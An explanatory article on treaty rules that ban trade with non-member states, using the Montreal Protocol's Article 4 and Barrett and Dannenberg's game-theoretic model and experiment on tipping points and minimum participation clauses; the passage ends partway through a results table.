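# Restrictions on trade with non-parties as a way to bring states into a treaty

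## Free riding, leakage and restrictions on trade with non-parties

A non-party trade restriction is a treaty rule that requires member states (parties) to ban or limit trade in certain goods or services with states that have not joined (non-parties). The best-known example is Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to phase out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Article 4 bans trade in those chemicals between parties and non-parties. Treaties on other subjects have similar rules, and some proposals for a treaty on artificial intelligence would reserve the specialised processors that AI runs on for members. In each case, the hope is that states that would otherwise leave the work to others will join to keep their trade.

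### Why states leave the work to others

Many treaties exist to supply a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they helped to produce it. An intact ozone layer protects every country from ultraviolet radiation, and nobody can withhold that protection from a country that keeps making the chemicals that damage it. Each government therefore has a reason not to contribute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Free Rider Problem* sets out the reasoning: if others produce the good, I get it without contributing; if they do not, my contribution alone will not produce it; so either way I do better by not contributing. A state free rides when it benefits from a treaty without taking on the burdens of joining it.

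A government can use taxes and fines to curb free riding within its own country. Participation in a treaty is voluntary, however, and the economist Scott Barrett (1999) points out in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that no third party can effectively enforce agreements between states. The members themselves must therefore give states reasons to join and comply.

Climate policy shows what happens when nothing deters free riding. In 1988 a conference in Toronto concluded that the world should cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 20 per cent by 2005. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each pledged to cut their own emissions by that much. None of them did, according to Barrett (2008) in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, and global emissions rose by 32 per cent through 2004. Barrett's explanation is that cutting emissions alone is costly for a country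 and brings it little benefit.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the coordination game

Game theorists describe this situation as a prisoner's dilemma. The game takes its name from a story about two arrested accomplices: each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both stayed silent. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, use a version for many countries. In their laboratory experiment, a player that does not contribute to the public good keeps 5 points, while each contribution gives 2 points to everyone, the contributor included. With five countries, the payoffs to any one of them look like this:

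| Other countries that contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from contributing | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Payoff from not contributing | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |

In every column the country is 3 points better off if it does not contribute. So nobody contributes and each country gets 5, although each would get 10 if all contributed. The four corner figures also follow the order that defines the two-player game in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997): a lone defector gets the most (13), followed by each country when all cooperate (10), each country when all defect (5), and a lone cooperator (2).

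In a coordination game, each player's best choice depends on what the others do. Drivers, for example, care little whether they keep left or right, but each wants to do what the rest are doing. In the kind of coordination game that matters for treaties, a state does better by joining if enough others join and by staying out if they do not, so high and low participation are both stable.

Trade restrictions can turn the first game into the second. Members can refuse to trade with a free rider, even though they cannot exclude it from the benefits of protecting the ozone layer. Barrett and Dannenberg attribute this difference to the number of players. Trade takes place between pairs of countries, so each can respond directly to the other. A global public good involves all countries at once, so they cannot single out the one that free rides.

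Suppose, then, that each of the five countries also gains 2 points from every country it trades with. Suppose too that treaty members contribute to the public good and trade only with one another, while outsiders can still trade among themselves. The table changes:

| Other countries that have joined | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from joining | 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 18 |
| Payoff from staying out | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 |

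The bottom row is flat because each new member gives the outsider 2 points of public good and takes away 2 points of trade. A state loses heavily by joining if nobody else has joined, and still does no better by joining if two others have. If three others have joined, it does better by joining, and from there on no member wants to leave. The tipping point is the number of other members above which a state does better by joining. Here it is two, and in general it depends on how the loss of trade compares with the gain from free riding.

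The underlying free-rider problem remains. As Barrett notes in the 1999 article, the decision to participate can resemble a coordination game while the task the treaty sets its members is still a prisoner's dilemma. If members drop the trade ban, not contributing regains its 3-point advantage.

A treaty can have full membership and still fail, because states can free ride inside it if its terms are weak enough for everyone to sign. When Barrett wrote in 2008, nearly every state had joined the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, and compliance was perfect because the convention did not oblige its parties to cut emissions. A trade ban that brings states into such a treaty achieves very little.

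### Leakage

Free riders contribute nothing to a treaty's goal, while leakage also undoes part of what its members have achieved. If a country joins a climate treaty and a cement works there has to pay for its emissions, the owner may close it, build a similar works across the border in a country that has not joined, and ship the cement back to the same customers. The member's recorded emissions fall, the neighbour's rise by about as much, and the total is roughly unchanged. If the new works is dirtier, total emissions rise. The European Commission's *Carbon leakage* uses the term for the transfer of emissions that occurs when strict climate policies lead companies to relocate production to countries with weaker limits.

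Leakage can occur even if no factory moves. When some countries limit emissions, Barrett explains, energy-intensive industries in other countries gain a cost advantage and expand. Governments anticipate this, and that expectation alone can weaken a treaty. Concern about leakage was one reason the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement that capped the emissions of industrialised countries. Canada and Japan then feared leakage to the United States, and before ratifying they insisted on generous credit for the carbon that their forests and land absorb. These credits kept both countries in the treaty but reduced its effect.

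### Compliance penalties, border taxes and export controls

Three other uses of trade pressure resemble a non-party trade restriction and work differently.

Restrictions on trade with non-parties are meant to persuade states to join a treaty. They differ from compliance penalties, which fall on members that have broken the rules, because a non-party never accepted those rules. For example, the United States imposed tariffs on imported steel in 2002, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) found them unlawful. The United States and the European Union both belong to the WTO, whose rules allowed the EU to respond with tariffs of its own. The EU planned to impose them in December 2003 on politically sensitive American goods, including Florida citrus. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before that date.

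A treaty must deter states both from staying out and from breaking its rules once they join. A state can escape penalties that apply only to members by giving notice and leaving, and penalties that apply only to non-parties by joining and then ignoring its obligations. Canada, for example, joined Kyoto and in 2005 was emitting about 30 per cent more than its target allowed, but a ban on trade with non-parties would not have applied to it. Barrett argues that participation is harder to enforce than compliance. The most serious breach a treaty needs to deter is a member behaving exactly as it would outside the treaty, so a credible punishment large enough to keep states from staying out is also large enough to deter lesser breaches. The argument assumes that members would impose the same punishment on a fellow member.

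Climate border taxes only equalise costs. If a domestic steelmaker has to buy a €50 permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, and making a tonne of steel releases two tonnes, an importer pays €100 on each tonne of foreign steel. The European Commission proposed a carbon levy of this kind in 2021. According to the European Parliament's *Carbon leakage*, the levy ensures that imports are not cheaper than the equivalent EU product. This removes the reward for relocating, and it can make joining a climate treaty easier by reducing fears of leakage. But the exporter's country still benefits from other countries' emission cuts without making its own. Barrett concludes that free riding would remain.

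Unilateral export controls are one country's decision not to sell certain goods to certain buyers. The United States, for example, has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Such controls may slow the buyer down, and they may be negotiable, but there is no treaty that China could join, on the same terms as the other members, to have them lifted. A state facing a restriction on trade with non-parties can have it lifted by joining the treaty. Without that option, a ban can deny a state the goods but gives it no reason to take on the treaty's obligations.

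### What a restriction is for

Barrett accepts two justifiable purposes for trade restrictions in a climate agreement. They can neutralise leakage, or they can deter states from staying out.

A ban on trade with non-parties in the goods that a treaty controls can reduce both leakage and free riding. It stops leakage because a factory that moves to a non-party loses its customers in the member states. According to *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action*, one effect of the Montreal Protocol was that industries could not relocate to non-parties and still sell into the members' markets. The ban also discourages free riding because countries that stay out lose trade, and they lose more as the treaty grows. *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, published by Inside Climate News, describes how the refrigerant market shrank for countries outside the Montreal Protocol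 as more countries joined.

The two purposes call for different designs, though. A measure against leakage should match the cost advantage of the outsider's producers, so members need to know how each product was made. For greenhouse gases that is nearly impossible, because two identical products from the same country can have caused very different emissions, depending on where each factory got its electricity. A measure meant to bring states in can be much cruder, because its aim is to coerce. Ideally, members never impose it. If every state joins to avoid the ban, production cannot leak to non-parties, because there are none.

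Coercing states into a treaty raises the question of who decides what each country ought to do. Barrett warns that blunt trade restrictions in support of an unfair agreement would lack legitimacy and might only provoke non-parties to restrict trade in return. In the 1999 article, he limits the acceptable targets to free riders. A state that gains nothing from the public good is not free riding, and a threat may well force it to contribute without making the result fair. He therefore wants payments to poorer countries to accompany the penalties.

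### Three conditions

The threat of losing trade keeps a state in the treaty only if the state would lose more than it would save by leaving. In the second table, a state that leaves the full treaty saves 3 points and loses 8 points of trade. If trade were worth only half a point per partner, the state would lose only 2 points, so it would leave. The loss should be measured after the state has found other suppliers or customers, or has learned to make the goods itself. A ban on goods with easy substitutes may be legally strict but not change any state's decision.

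The threat must also be credible, meaning that the members would have an interest in carrying it out if a state stayed out. The second table assumes that they do carry it out. With four countries in and one out, each member loses 2 points by refusing to trade with the outsider. If the outsider expects all four to keep trading with it anyway, it gets 21 points by staying out and 18 by joining, so it stays out. Heavier penalties do not solve this, because they usually do more harm to the members that impose them, so a penalty severe enough to be effective can be harder to believe. Leakage can make the threat credible, because members who would lose production to the outsider have their own reason to shut its goods out. Barrett considers this the main reason the Montreal threat was credible.

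Finally, enough states have to join to get the treaty started. In the second table, the first country to join falls from 13 points to 2, and the second and third do badly too, even though all five would be better off if they all joined. A minimum participation clause, under which the treaty or its trade ban takes effect only once a stated number or share of states has joined, protects the early joiners. If the number is four in the example, the first country to join risks nothing, because nobody contributes and everyone trades as before until a fourth joins. Each member then has 14 points instead of 13, and the fifth country gains by joining. In Barrett and Dannenberg's multilateral treaty, the obligations likewise start only when membership has passed the tipping point. Four governments still have to see the advantage of linking trade to the treaty and agree to do it.

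## What the Montreal Protocol bans and when

The Montreal Protocol has both a ban on trade with non-parties and a minimum participation clause. The trade ban, Article 4, initially covered eight chemicals. Five were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, aerosol cans, foams and cleaning solvents, and three were halons, used to put out fires. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), the 1987 terms required parties to halve their production and consumption of the five CFCs by 1998 and to freeze halons at their 1986 level. At later meetings, the parties turned these limits into complete phase-outs, added more chemicals, and extended Article 4 from eight paragraphs to twenty-six.

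### The conditions for starting

Article 16 allowed the Protocol to enter into force on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven states or regional organisations had ratified it, and if these accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals. The consumption requirement was much harder to meet than the number of ratifications, as figures in the OECD's review suggest. These cover nineteen countries and the European Community, and weight each chemical by the damage it does to ozone. The total for 1986 is about 1.15 million tons, of which the United States consumed 364,000 and the Community 343,000. Their combined share is just short of two-thirds, and adding Japan's 135,000 tons brings it above that level. Without the United States, almost every other consumer on the list would have had to ratify, including Russia and China.

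Enough governments ratified in time for the treaty to take effect on the planned date. Because of the consumption test, most of the market was inside the treaty before any trade ban began, so members gave up relatively little trade by banning it with non-parties. If the treaty had required only a number of states, eleven small countries could have brought it into force and then cut themselves off from the large CFC producers. The first amendments had no consumption test and needed only twenty ratifications.

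### Imports and exports of the chemicals

Paragraph 1 of the original Article 4 required parties to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties within one year of the treaty's entry into force. The ban began on 1 January 1990. The original wording is in *Article 4*, from the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty.

The 1987 rules on exports differed for developing and developed countries. From 1 January 1993, paragraph 2 of Article 4 prohibited developing-country parties from exporting the chemicals to non-parties. Developed countries could still do so, but those exports now counted towards their consumption limits. *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) defines a country's consumption as its production plus imports minus exports, and from 1993 on, Article 3 no longer let a party subtract exports to non-parties.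 Suppose a party makes 100 tonnes of CFCs, imports none and sells 10 tonnes to a non-party each year. Its consumption is 90 tonnes in 1992 but 100 tonnes in 1993, although only 90 tonnes stay in the country. If its limit is 90 tonnes, it has to cut domestic use by 10 tonnes to keep making that sale. The OECD explains that this rule gave exporting countries a reason to persuade their customers to join.

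The London Amendment of 1990 replaced the uneven arrangement with an export ban for all parties, starting on the same day. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993), the amendment entered into force on 10 August 1992, less than five months before the ban was due to start, and 65 parties had ratified it by 31 July 1993. Parties that had not ratified it were still bound by the 1987 wording.

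Non-parties that sell CFCs lose customers through the import ban, and those that buy CFCs lose their suppliers through the export ban.

### Goods that contain the chemicals, and goods made with them

The Protocol's definition of a controlled substance excludes chemicals inside a manufactured product, unless the product is just a container for storing or carrying them. Paragraph 1 therefore covers a steel cylinder of refrigerant but not a refrigerator with CFCs in its pipes. Without a further rule, refrigerator production could have moved to non-parties.

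Paragraph 3 closes this gap. It gave the parties three years to draw up a list of products that contain the chemicals. The list, Annex D, took effect in May 1992 and has six categories:

- air conditioners for cars and trucks
- refrigerators, air conditioners and heat pumps for homes and businesses
- aerosol products, except medical ones
- portable fire extinguishers
- insulation boards, panels and pipe covers
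- prepolymers, which are ingredients for plastics such as foam.

Parties then had a year to ban imports of these goods from non-parties, although a party that had formally objected to the list did not have to comply. The parties never drew up similar lists for the chemicals they added in 1990 and 1992. Those chemicals were due to be phased out before a product ban could have started, and the main producers had already joined, so the parties decided that the lists would not justify the effort.

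Paragraph 4 went further and covered goods that were made with CFCs but contained none when finished, a huge range that included electronics and frozen food. The parties had five years to decide whether they could ban or restrict imports of such goods from non-parties. Their Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, a standing group of experts, studied the question in 1993. Laboratories could find traces of the chemicals in some goods at great expense, but no traces remained in others, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. The panel concluded that the cost of testing would far outweigh the benefit to the ozone layer.

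The parties agreed, and in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision V/17* they declare such a ban "not feasible" at this stage and ask the panel to review the matter at regular intervals. Paragraph 4 is still in the treaty, so they could in principle revive the idea, though a ban that depends on how a product was made also raises questions under trade law. Until the 1993 decision, a non-party that exported electronics had to consider that members might ban their import.

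### Technology and finance

A country that can no longer buy CFCs may try to make them. Paragraph 5 therefore told parties to discourage exports to non-parties of the technology for producing and using the chemicals, and the London Amendment strengthened this to "to the fullest practicable extent". Paragraph 6 is firmer but covers only government support. Parties may not offer new subsidies, aid, credits, guarantees or insurance for exports that would help a non-party produce the chemicals. Neither paragraph bans the exports themselves, so a private firm that needed no such support could still sell a non-party a CFC plant if its government did no more than discourage the sale.

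Paragraph 7 exempts equipment and technology that reduce emissions, for example by recycling, destroying or replacing the chemicals.

### Non-parties that comply

Under paragraph 8 of Article 4, the parties can lift the trade restrictions for a state that has not joined if a meeting of the parties finds that it fully complies with the treaty's limits on the chemicals and with Article 4. The state must also have submitted data to prove this. The 1987 version allowed exceptions only for imports from such a state. The London Amendment introduced a general export ban, so it extended the exceptions to exports.

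Colombia is the best example of a non-party exempted from the export ban. It had not yet joined when the parties met in Copenhagen in November 1992, and the ban would have cut it off from its suppliers in member states five weeks later. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/17B*, the parties note that Colombia had fully complied and sent its data, and they exempt it from 1 January 1993 until the Protocol and the London Amendment entered into force for it.

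They also offered other non-parties a temporary exemption from the export bans. According to *Decision IV/17C* (1992), in the environmental law database ECOLEX, a state could qualify by notifying the secretariat by 31 March 1993 that it complied and sending supporting data. The exemption would last until the parties took a final decision at their next meeting.

To qualify for the exemption, a non-party must also comply with Article 4, which means refusing to trade in the chemicals with other non-parties. Otherwise it could buy CFCs from members and resell them to states that members would not supply. For a developing country, the exemption's terms could also be stricter than those of membership. Article 5 lets developing countries that are parties delay their cuts by ten years if they consume less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person. Read literally, paragraph 8 held a developing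 country outside the treaty to the faster timetable.

Under paragraph 8, a non-party loses trade only if it fails to limit the chemicals. A non-party that makes the same cuts as the members is not free riding.

### A separate ban for each group of chemicals

The parties can speed up the phase-out of a chemical already in the treaty through an adjustment, which binds every party six months later. To add a new chemical, they need an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. A state could therefore have joined in 1987, kept its trade with other members and ignored every later addition.

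Paragraph 9, added by the London Amendment, treats a state as a non-party for any chemical if it has not agreed to the limits in force for that chemical. A state can therefore be a party for CFCs and a non-party for carbon tetrachloride, an industrial chemical that the London Amendment added. In 1997, according to the OECD, 163 countries had ratified the Protocol, 116 the London Amendment and 72 the Copenhagen Amendment of 1992. So 47 of the Protocol's members were non-parties for the chemicals added in London, and 91 were non-parties for those added in Copenhagen.

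The current text in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, together with the OECD's account and the Kigali Amendment of 2016, gives these starting dates:

| Chemicals | Source of the trade ban | Start of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Main CFCs and halons | Original Protocol (1987) and London Amendment (1990) | Imports 1 January 1990, exports 1 January 1993 |
| Other CFCs, carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform | London Amendment (1990) | August 1993 |
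| Hydrobromofluorocarbons (HBFCs) | Copenhagen Amendment (1992) | June 1995 |
| Methyl bromide, a pesticide | Montreal Amendment (1997) | Within a year of the amendment's entry into force |
| Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) | Beijing Amendment (1999) | 1 January 2004 |
| Bromochloromethane | Beijing Amendment (1999) | Within a year of the amendment's entry into force |
| Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) | Kigali Amendment (2016) | 1 January 2033 |

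Each amendment has its own trade penalty, but some are weak or took effect late. The OECD's summary of the controls records no identified uses of HBFCs in developing countries, so a developing country that rejected the Copenhagen Amendment in 1995 lost no important trade. The same amendment limited HCFCs, which many manufacturers had adopted to replace CFCs, but the ban on trading HCFCs with non-parties started only in 2004.

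Once that ban applied, even long-standing members of the Protocol could count as non-parties. The Ozone Secretariat's *Trade with non-parties in compliance with the Protocol* lists decisions that apply the paragraph 8 exemption to states in connection with the Beijing Amendment. These states include Belgium, Poland, Portugal, Tajikistan, Kenya and Bolivia.

### The long delay for HFCs

HFCs also replaced CFCs. They do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. A kilogram of HFC-134a, a common refrigerant, traps as much heat over a century as 1,430 kilograms of carbon dioxide. The *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2024) sets separate conditions for the limits on HFCs and for the ban on trading them with non-parties. The limits needed twenty ratifications and took effect on 1 January 2019. The trade ban needs seventy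 and cannot start before 1 January 2033. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/17* (2025) lists 169 ratifications by 7 November 2025, so the ban already has enough to start in 2033.

The Kigali Amendment's ban on trading HFCs with non-parties starts in 2033, by which time every group of members should have begun to cut. Most developed countries will have to be 70 per cent below their baseline by then. Most developing countries have to make their first reduction, of 10 per cent, in 2029, and a smaller group has until 2032. Until the ban starts, a state can stay out of the amendment and go on trading HFCs with its members.

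The amendment also bars states from ratifying it unless they have already ratified the Beijing Amendment or do so at the same time.

### What the negotiators wanted

The OECD finds that Article 4 had both of the purposes Barrett accepts, wider participation and less leakage. Looking back, the negotiators disagreed about which mattered more. Some considered maximum participation the main objective. Others thought the controls were chiefly meant to stop industry from migrating, and that higher participation was a side effect.

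The treaty's text gives some support to each view. The import bans, including the one on products, fit the concern that production would move to non-parties. The export bans do not stop a factory from moving, and may even give a non-party a reason to build its own. They make more sense as a way to limit what non-parties can use and press them to join. In 1987 the export ban applied only to developing-country parties, and the London Amendment extended it to all parties in 1990. That suggests participation became more important as the treaty developed, although the 1987 accounting rule already gave exporters a reason to urge their customers to join.

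### A small importer and a producer outside the treaty

Two hypothetical countries stay out of the Montreal Protocol while their trading partners join and ratify the London Amendment. One is a developing country of 5 million people that buys 500 tonnes of CFCs a year and makes none. The other makes 20,000 tonnes a year, uses 14,000, and sells 5,000 to parties and 1,000 to other non-parties.

The small importer is unaffected in 1990 because it has no CFCs to sell. In 1993 its suppliers in member countries have to stop selling to it. It must then find a producer outside the treaty, or its mechanics will have no CFCs to refill leaking refrigerators. If it joined, it could go on buying. It uses 0.1 kilograms per person, which is under the limit of 0.3, so it qualifies for the ten-year delay. It could increase its consumption to 1,500 tonnes before a freeze in 1999, and it would have until 2010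 to phase CFCs out. Developed countries may also exceed their own production limits somewhat to supply countries like this one. Joining would therefore give the small importer more CFCs in the 1990s than staying out.

The producer, by contrast, loses its 5,000 tonnes of sales to members in 1990, a quarter of its output. By May 1993 its manufacturers also lose members' markets for refrigerators, air-conditioning units and the other products on the list. The export ban does not affect the producer's own supply and may even bring it business, since the small importer now has few other places to buy its 500 tonnes. Those sales last only until the small importer joins and has to ban imports from non-parties.

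Article 4 does not stop the producer from making 14,000 tonnes a year for its home market. If it had joined as a developed country, it would have had to end nearly all of that consumption by the end of 1995. A producer with a large home market and few exports could therefore lose more by joining than by staying out, and the bans were least likely to persuade the countries whose production mattered most to join. To win over the large developing countries, the parties also set up a fund to help pay for the phase-out.

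## How a trade penalty creates a tipping point

As more of their trading partners joined the Montreal Protocol, the small importer and the producer would both lose more by staying out. Barrett and Dannenberg model a treaty whose members put tariffs on the goods of non-parties, and work out how many countries have to join before the next one does better by joining. They had climate change in mind, but the model applies to any public good that countries can supply only at their own expense.

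### Trade and the public good as separate games

The model has N identical countries, and each trades with all the others. For every partner, a country decides whether to put a tariff on that partner's goods. A tariff harms the partner but can benefit the country that imposes it, for example if foreign sellers cut their prices to keep the market. Barrett, in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Climate Change*, uses four letters for what a country can get from its trade with one partner:

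| | Partner sets no tariff | Partner sets a tariff |
|---|---|---|
| Country sets no tariff | b | d |
| Country sets a tariff | a | c |

From best to worst, the payoffs rank a > b > c > d. Each country does better with a tariff whatever its partner does, yet both prefer free trade (b) to a tariff war (c). This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a trade agreement solves it by having members drop their tariffs against one another and keep them against everyone else. A country that joins gets b instead of c from each member and loses nothing in its trade with non-members, so in the model every country joins.

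A contribution to the public good gives β to every country, including the contributor, while a country that does not contribute keeps α. If k others contribute, a country gets β(k + 1) by contributing and α + βk by not contributing. The difference, α − β, is the gain from free riding, and it is the same however many others contribute. In the model, this gain is positive and βN is greater than α, so every country is better off if all contribute than if none do. In the earlier five-country tables, α was 5 and β was 2, so a country gained 3 points by free riding.

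A linked agreement makes free trade with its members conditional on contributing. Members contribute, trade freely with one another and put tariffs on non-members. Non-members contribute nothing and trade freely among themselves.

### If non-parties cannot retaliate

Suppose first that non-members impose no tariffs, even on countries that tax their goods. The economist William Nordhaus made the same assumption in his 2015 model of a climate club. When k other countries have joined, a country's payoffs are:

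- joining: β(k + 1) + bk + a(N − k − 1)
- staying out: α + βk + dk + b(N − k − 1)

A member trades freely with the k others and gains from taxing the N − k − 1 countries outside. A non-member benefits from k contributions without making one, faces tariffs from k countries and trades freely with the rest. Subtracting the second payoff from the first gives the advantage of joining:

(b − d)k + (a − b)(N − k − 1) − (α − β)

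The first part is the harm that a country avoids when members stop taxing its goods. The second is what it gains by taxing the outsiders, and the third is the free riding it gives up. At the tipping point, these add up to zero. Collecting the terms that contain k and solving for it gives:

k = [(α − β) − (a − b)(N − 1)] / [(b − d) − (a − b)]

This number is a tipping point only if a country would rather stay out when nobody else has joined and would rather join when everyone else has. A country that joins alone can tax all the others, which gains it (a − b)(N − 1). A country that joins last escapes the tariffs of all the others, which is worth (b − d)(N − 1). Each of these trade gains can be larger or smaller than the gain from free riding, α − β, so there are four possible games:

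| Trade gain from joining alone | Trade gain from joining last | Game | Who joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below α − β | Below α − β | Prisoner's dilemma | Nobody |
| Above α − β | Below α − β | Chicken | Some countries |
| Below α − β | Above α − β | Coordination game | Everyone or nobody |
| Above α − β | Above α − β | Cooperation game | Everyone |

Chicken is named after a dare in which two drivers race towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. In the treaty version, the first countries to join gain from taxing many outsiders. As membership grows, fewer outsiders are left to tax, so the remaining countries prefer to stay out. In a cooperation game, trade matters so much that a country joins even if nobody else does.

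### If non-parties can retaliate

A non-member that faces a tariff does better with a tariff of its own, because c is greater than d. Barrett and Dannenberg therefore expect non-members to retaliate unless something stops them. Trade between a member and a non-member is then worth only c to each:

- joining: β(k + 1) + bk + c(N − k − 1)
- staying out: α + βk + ck + b(N − k − 1)

The advantage of joining becomes (b − c)k − (b − c)(N − k − 1) − (α − β). It is zero when:

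k = (N − 1)/2 + (α − β) / [2(b − c)]

The second term is always positive, so a country gains from joining only if more than half of the others have joined. It now faces tariff wars either way, with non-members if it joins and with members if it stays out. Considering trade alone, it does better in the larger group. When exactly half of the others have joined, the two groups offer the same trade, and the gain from free riding makes staying out the better choice. Each further member improves the case for joining by 2(b − c), because a country that joins has one more free-trading partner and a country that stays out has one more tariff war. The second term is the number of members beyond half needed to make up for α − β.

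Retaliation also reduces the four games to two. The first country to join gives up free riding and faces a tariff war with all the others, so no country joins alone. This rules out chicken and the cooperation game. If avoiding a tariff war with everyone is worth more than free riding ((b − c)(N − 1) > α − β), the result is a coordination game. If it is worth less, nobody joins.

A complete ban like Montreal's fits this second formula better than the first. A tariff can profit the country that imposes it, but a ban ends the trade for both sides, even if the outsider doesn't retaliate. The payoff c is then what a country has left without that trade. In the earlier five-country example, trade with a partner was worth 2 points and no trade was worth nothing. The formula gives 2 + 3/4 = 2.75, so a country gains by joining once three others are in, as the table showed. If outsiders also retaliate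 against other goods, both sides lose more. The tipping point then falls towards half, because being in the smaller group is worse, but countries also lose more if the attempt fails.

### An illustration with ten countries

The following invented numbers illustrate the two formulas. Let N = 10, α = 5 and β = 2, so free riding again gains a country 3 points. Trade with one partner is worth a = 5.2, b = 5, c = 4.5 or d = 4.

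Without retaliation, a country that joins alone gains 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 points on trade, which is less than 3. A country that joins last gains 1 × 9 = 9, which is more. This is a coordination game, and its tipping point is (3 − 1.8) / (1 − 0.2) = 1.5. With retaliation, the tipping point is 9/2 + 3 / (2 × 0.5) = 7.5. The payoffs at both ends of the range are:

| Other countries that have joined | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
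|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining, no retaliation | 48.8 | 50.6 | 52.4 | 61.4 | 63.2 | 65 |
| Staying out, no retaliation | 50 | 51 | 52 | 57 | 58 | 59 |
| Joining, retaliation | 42.5 | 45 | 47.5 | 60 | 62.5 | 65 |
| Staying out, retaliation | 50 | 51.5 | 53 | 60.5 | 62 | 63.5 |

Two countries must join before a third wants to if outsiders cannot retaliate, and eight must join before a ninth wants to if they can. Full membership is worth 65 points to each country in both cases, because no outsiders remain to tax or to retaliate. But the first country to join loses 1.2 points without retaliation and 7.5 with it.

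The tipping point also matters to a country that doesn't know what the others will do. If it thinks each of the other nine is as likely to join as not, it should expect four or five to join. Joining is then the better bet without retaliation, when the tipping point is 1.5, but staying out is better with retaliation, which raises it to 7.5. In this model, retaliation always puts the tipping point above half the number of other countries, so a country this uncertain always has reason to stay out when it expects retaliation, even though all would be better off if all joined.

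The outcome also depends on how much a country gains from free riding. With the same trade payoffs, changing only that gain produces these results:

| Gain from free riding | Without retaliation | With retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone joins | Tipping point 5.5 |
| 3 | Tipping point 1.5 | Tipping point 7.5 |
| 6 | Tipping point 5.25 | Nobody joins |
| 10 | Nobody joins | Nobody joins |

A tariff that would bring every country into a cheap treaty may therefore have no effect on participation in an expensive one. Retaliation makes this worse, and in the third row it removes the tipping point.

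### How a minimum participation clause protects early joiners

Barrett and Dannenberg describe a treaty with a minimum participation clause as a game in three stages. Each country first decides whether to sign. The signatories then decide together whether to contribute and impose tariffs. Finally, each non-signatory chooses either to contribute, which spares it the tariffs, or to free ride and retaliate.

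The game is solved backward from its last stage. If the number of signatories is above the tipping point, the remaining countries do best by contributing. The signatories know this, so they contribute first. If there are too few signatories, the others would not follow, so the signatories do not contribute and lose nothing by having signed. A country therefore cannot be worse off for signing at the first stage, and it may be better off.

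In the ten-country example with retaliation, the clause would require eight signatures. If the treaty were already in force with seven members, an eighth country would get 60 points by joining and 60.5 by staying out. Under the clause, the treaty does not take effect without the eighth signature, so that country chooses between 60 points and the 50 that every country has without a treaty. Once eight have joined, the tariffs make joining the better choice for the ninth and tenth. Without the tariffs, each of those two would gain 3 points by staying out, and the treaty would stop at eight members.

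Setting the minimum membership by rounding the tipping point up to the next whole number can leave members worse off. In the five-country example, the minimum would be three, but three members would have 10 points each, compared with 13 before the treaty. They gain only if a fourth country joins, which the theory assumes will happen. Requiring four members, as in the earlier example, removes that risk, but a higher minimum also gives each reluctant government more power to delay the treaty's start.

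The countries in the model are all the same size, so the number of members is enough to measure how much of the market an outsider would lose. When countries differ in size, a consumption test like Montreal's measures that loss more directly. Barrett had already modelled the Montreal ban as a tipping game in 1997, and the economist Ulrich Wagner later estimated that early ratifications encouraged other countries to ratify.

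### The laboratory test

In theory, nobody has a reason not to sign. To test whether people recognize this, Barrett and Dannenberg ran an experiment with 600 students at two German universities. The students played at computers in groups of five and knew one another only by number. In each round, they handed in either a red card, which contributed to the public good, or a black card, which did not. The instructions did not mention trade or public goods. Students received one euro for every 25 points they earned.

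Each group played 25 rounds in five blocks. In the first block, everyone had free trade whether or not they contributed. Before each of the other four blocks, the group voted on whether to link trade to contributions. In a linked game, contributors and non-contributors imposed tariffs on each other.

The experiment used α = 5, β = 2 and c = 0. Free trade with one partner was worth 3 points in the high version and 1 point in the low version. By the second formula, the tipping points are 2.5 and 3.5. A student's payoffs in the linked games were:

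| Other students who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High trade gains, contributing | 2 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 22 |
| High trade gains, not contributing | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| Low trade gains, contributing | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| Low trade gains, not contributing | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |

The groups also voted under different rules. Under the unilateral rule, a single vote for linkage put all five students in the linked game, and each was free to play either card. The multilateral rule worked like a minimum participation clause, with linkage needing three votes in the high version and four in the low version, the next whole numbers above the tipping points. If it passed, the students who had voted for it had to contribute for the next five rounds, while the others could play either card.

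There were 20 groups for each combination of rule and trade gains. In the high version, 19 groups linked at least once under each rule. Under the unilateral rule, 15 of them succeeded in getting nearly everyone to contribute and four failed. Under the multilateral rule, almost all succeeded. The difference was larger in the low version. All 20 unilateral groups tried linkage, but fewer than half succeeded. Only 15 multilateral groups tried it, and they succeeded. The results after the first and last votes show how this developed:

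| Rule and trade gains | Groups that linked, first and last vote | Contributions in linked groups | Average payoff in linked groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral, high | 80%, then 80% | 85%, then 94% | 18.9, then 21.7 |
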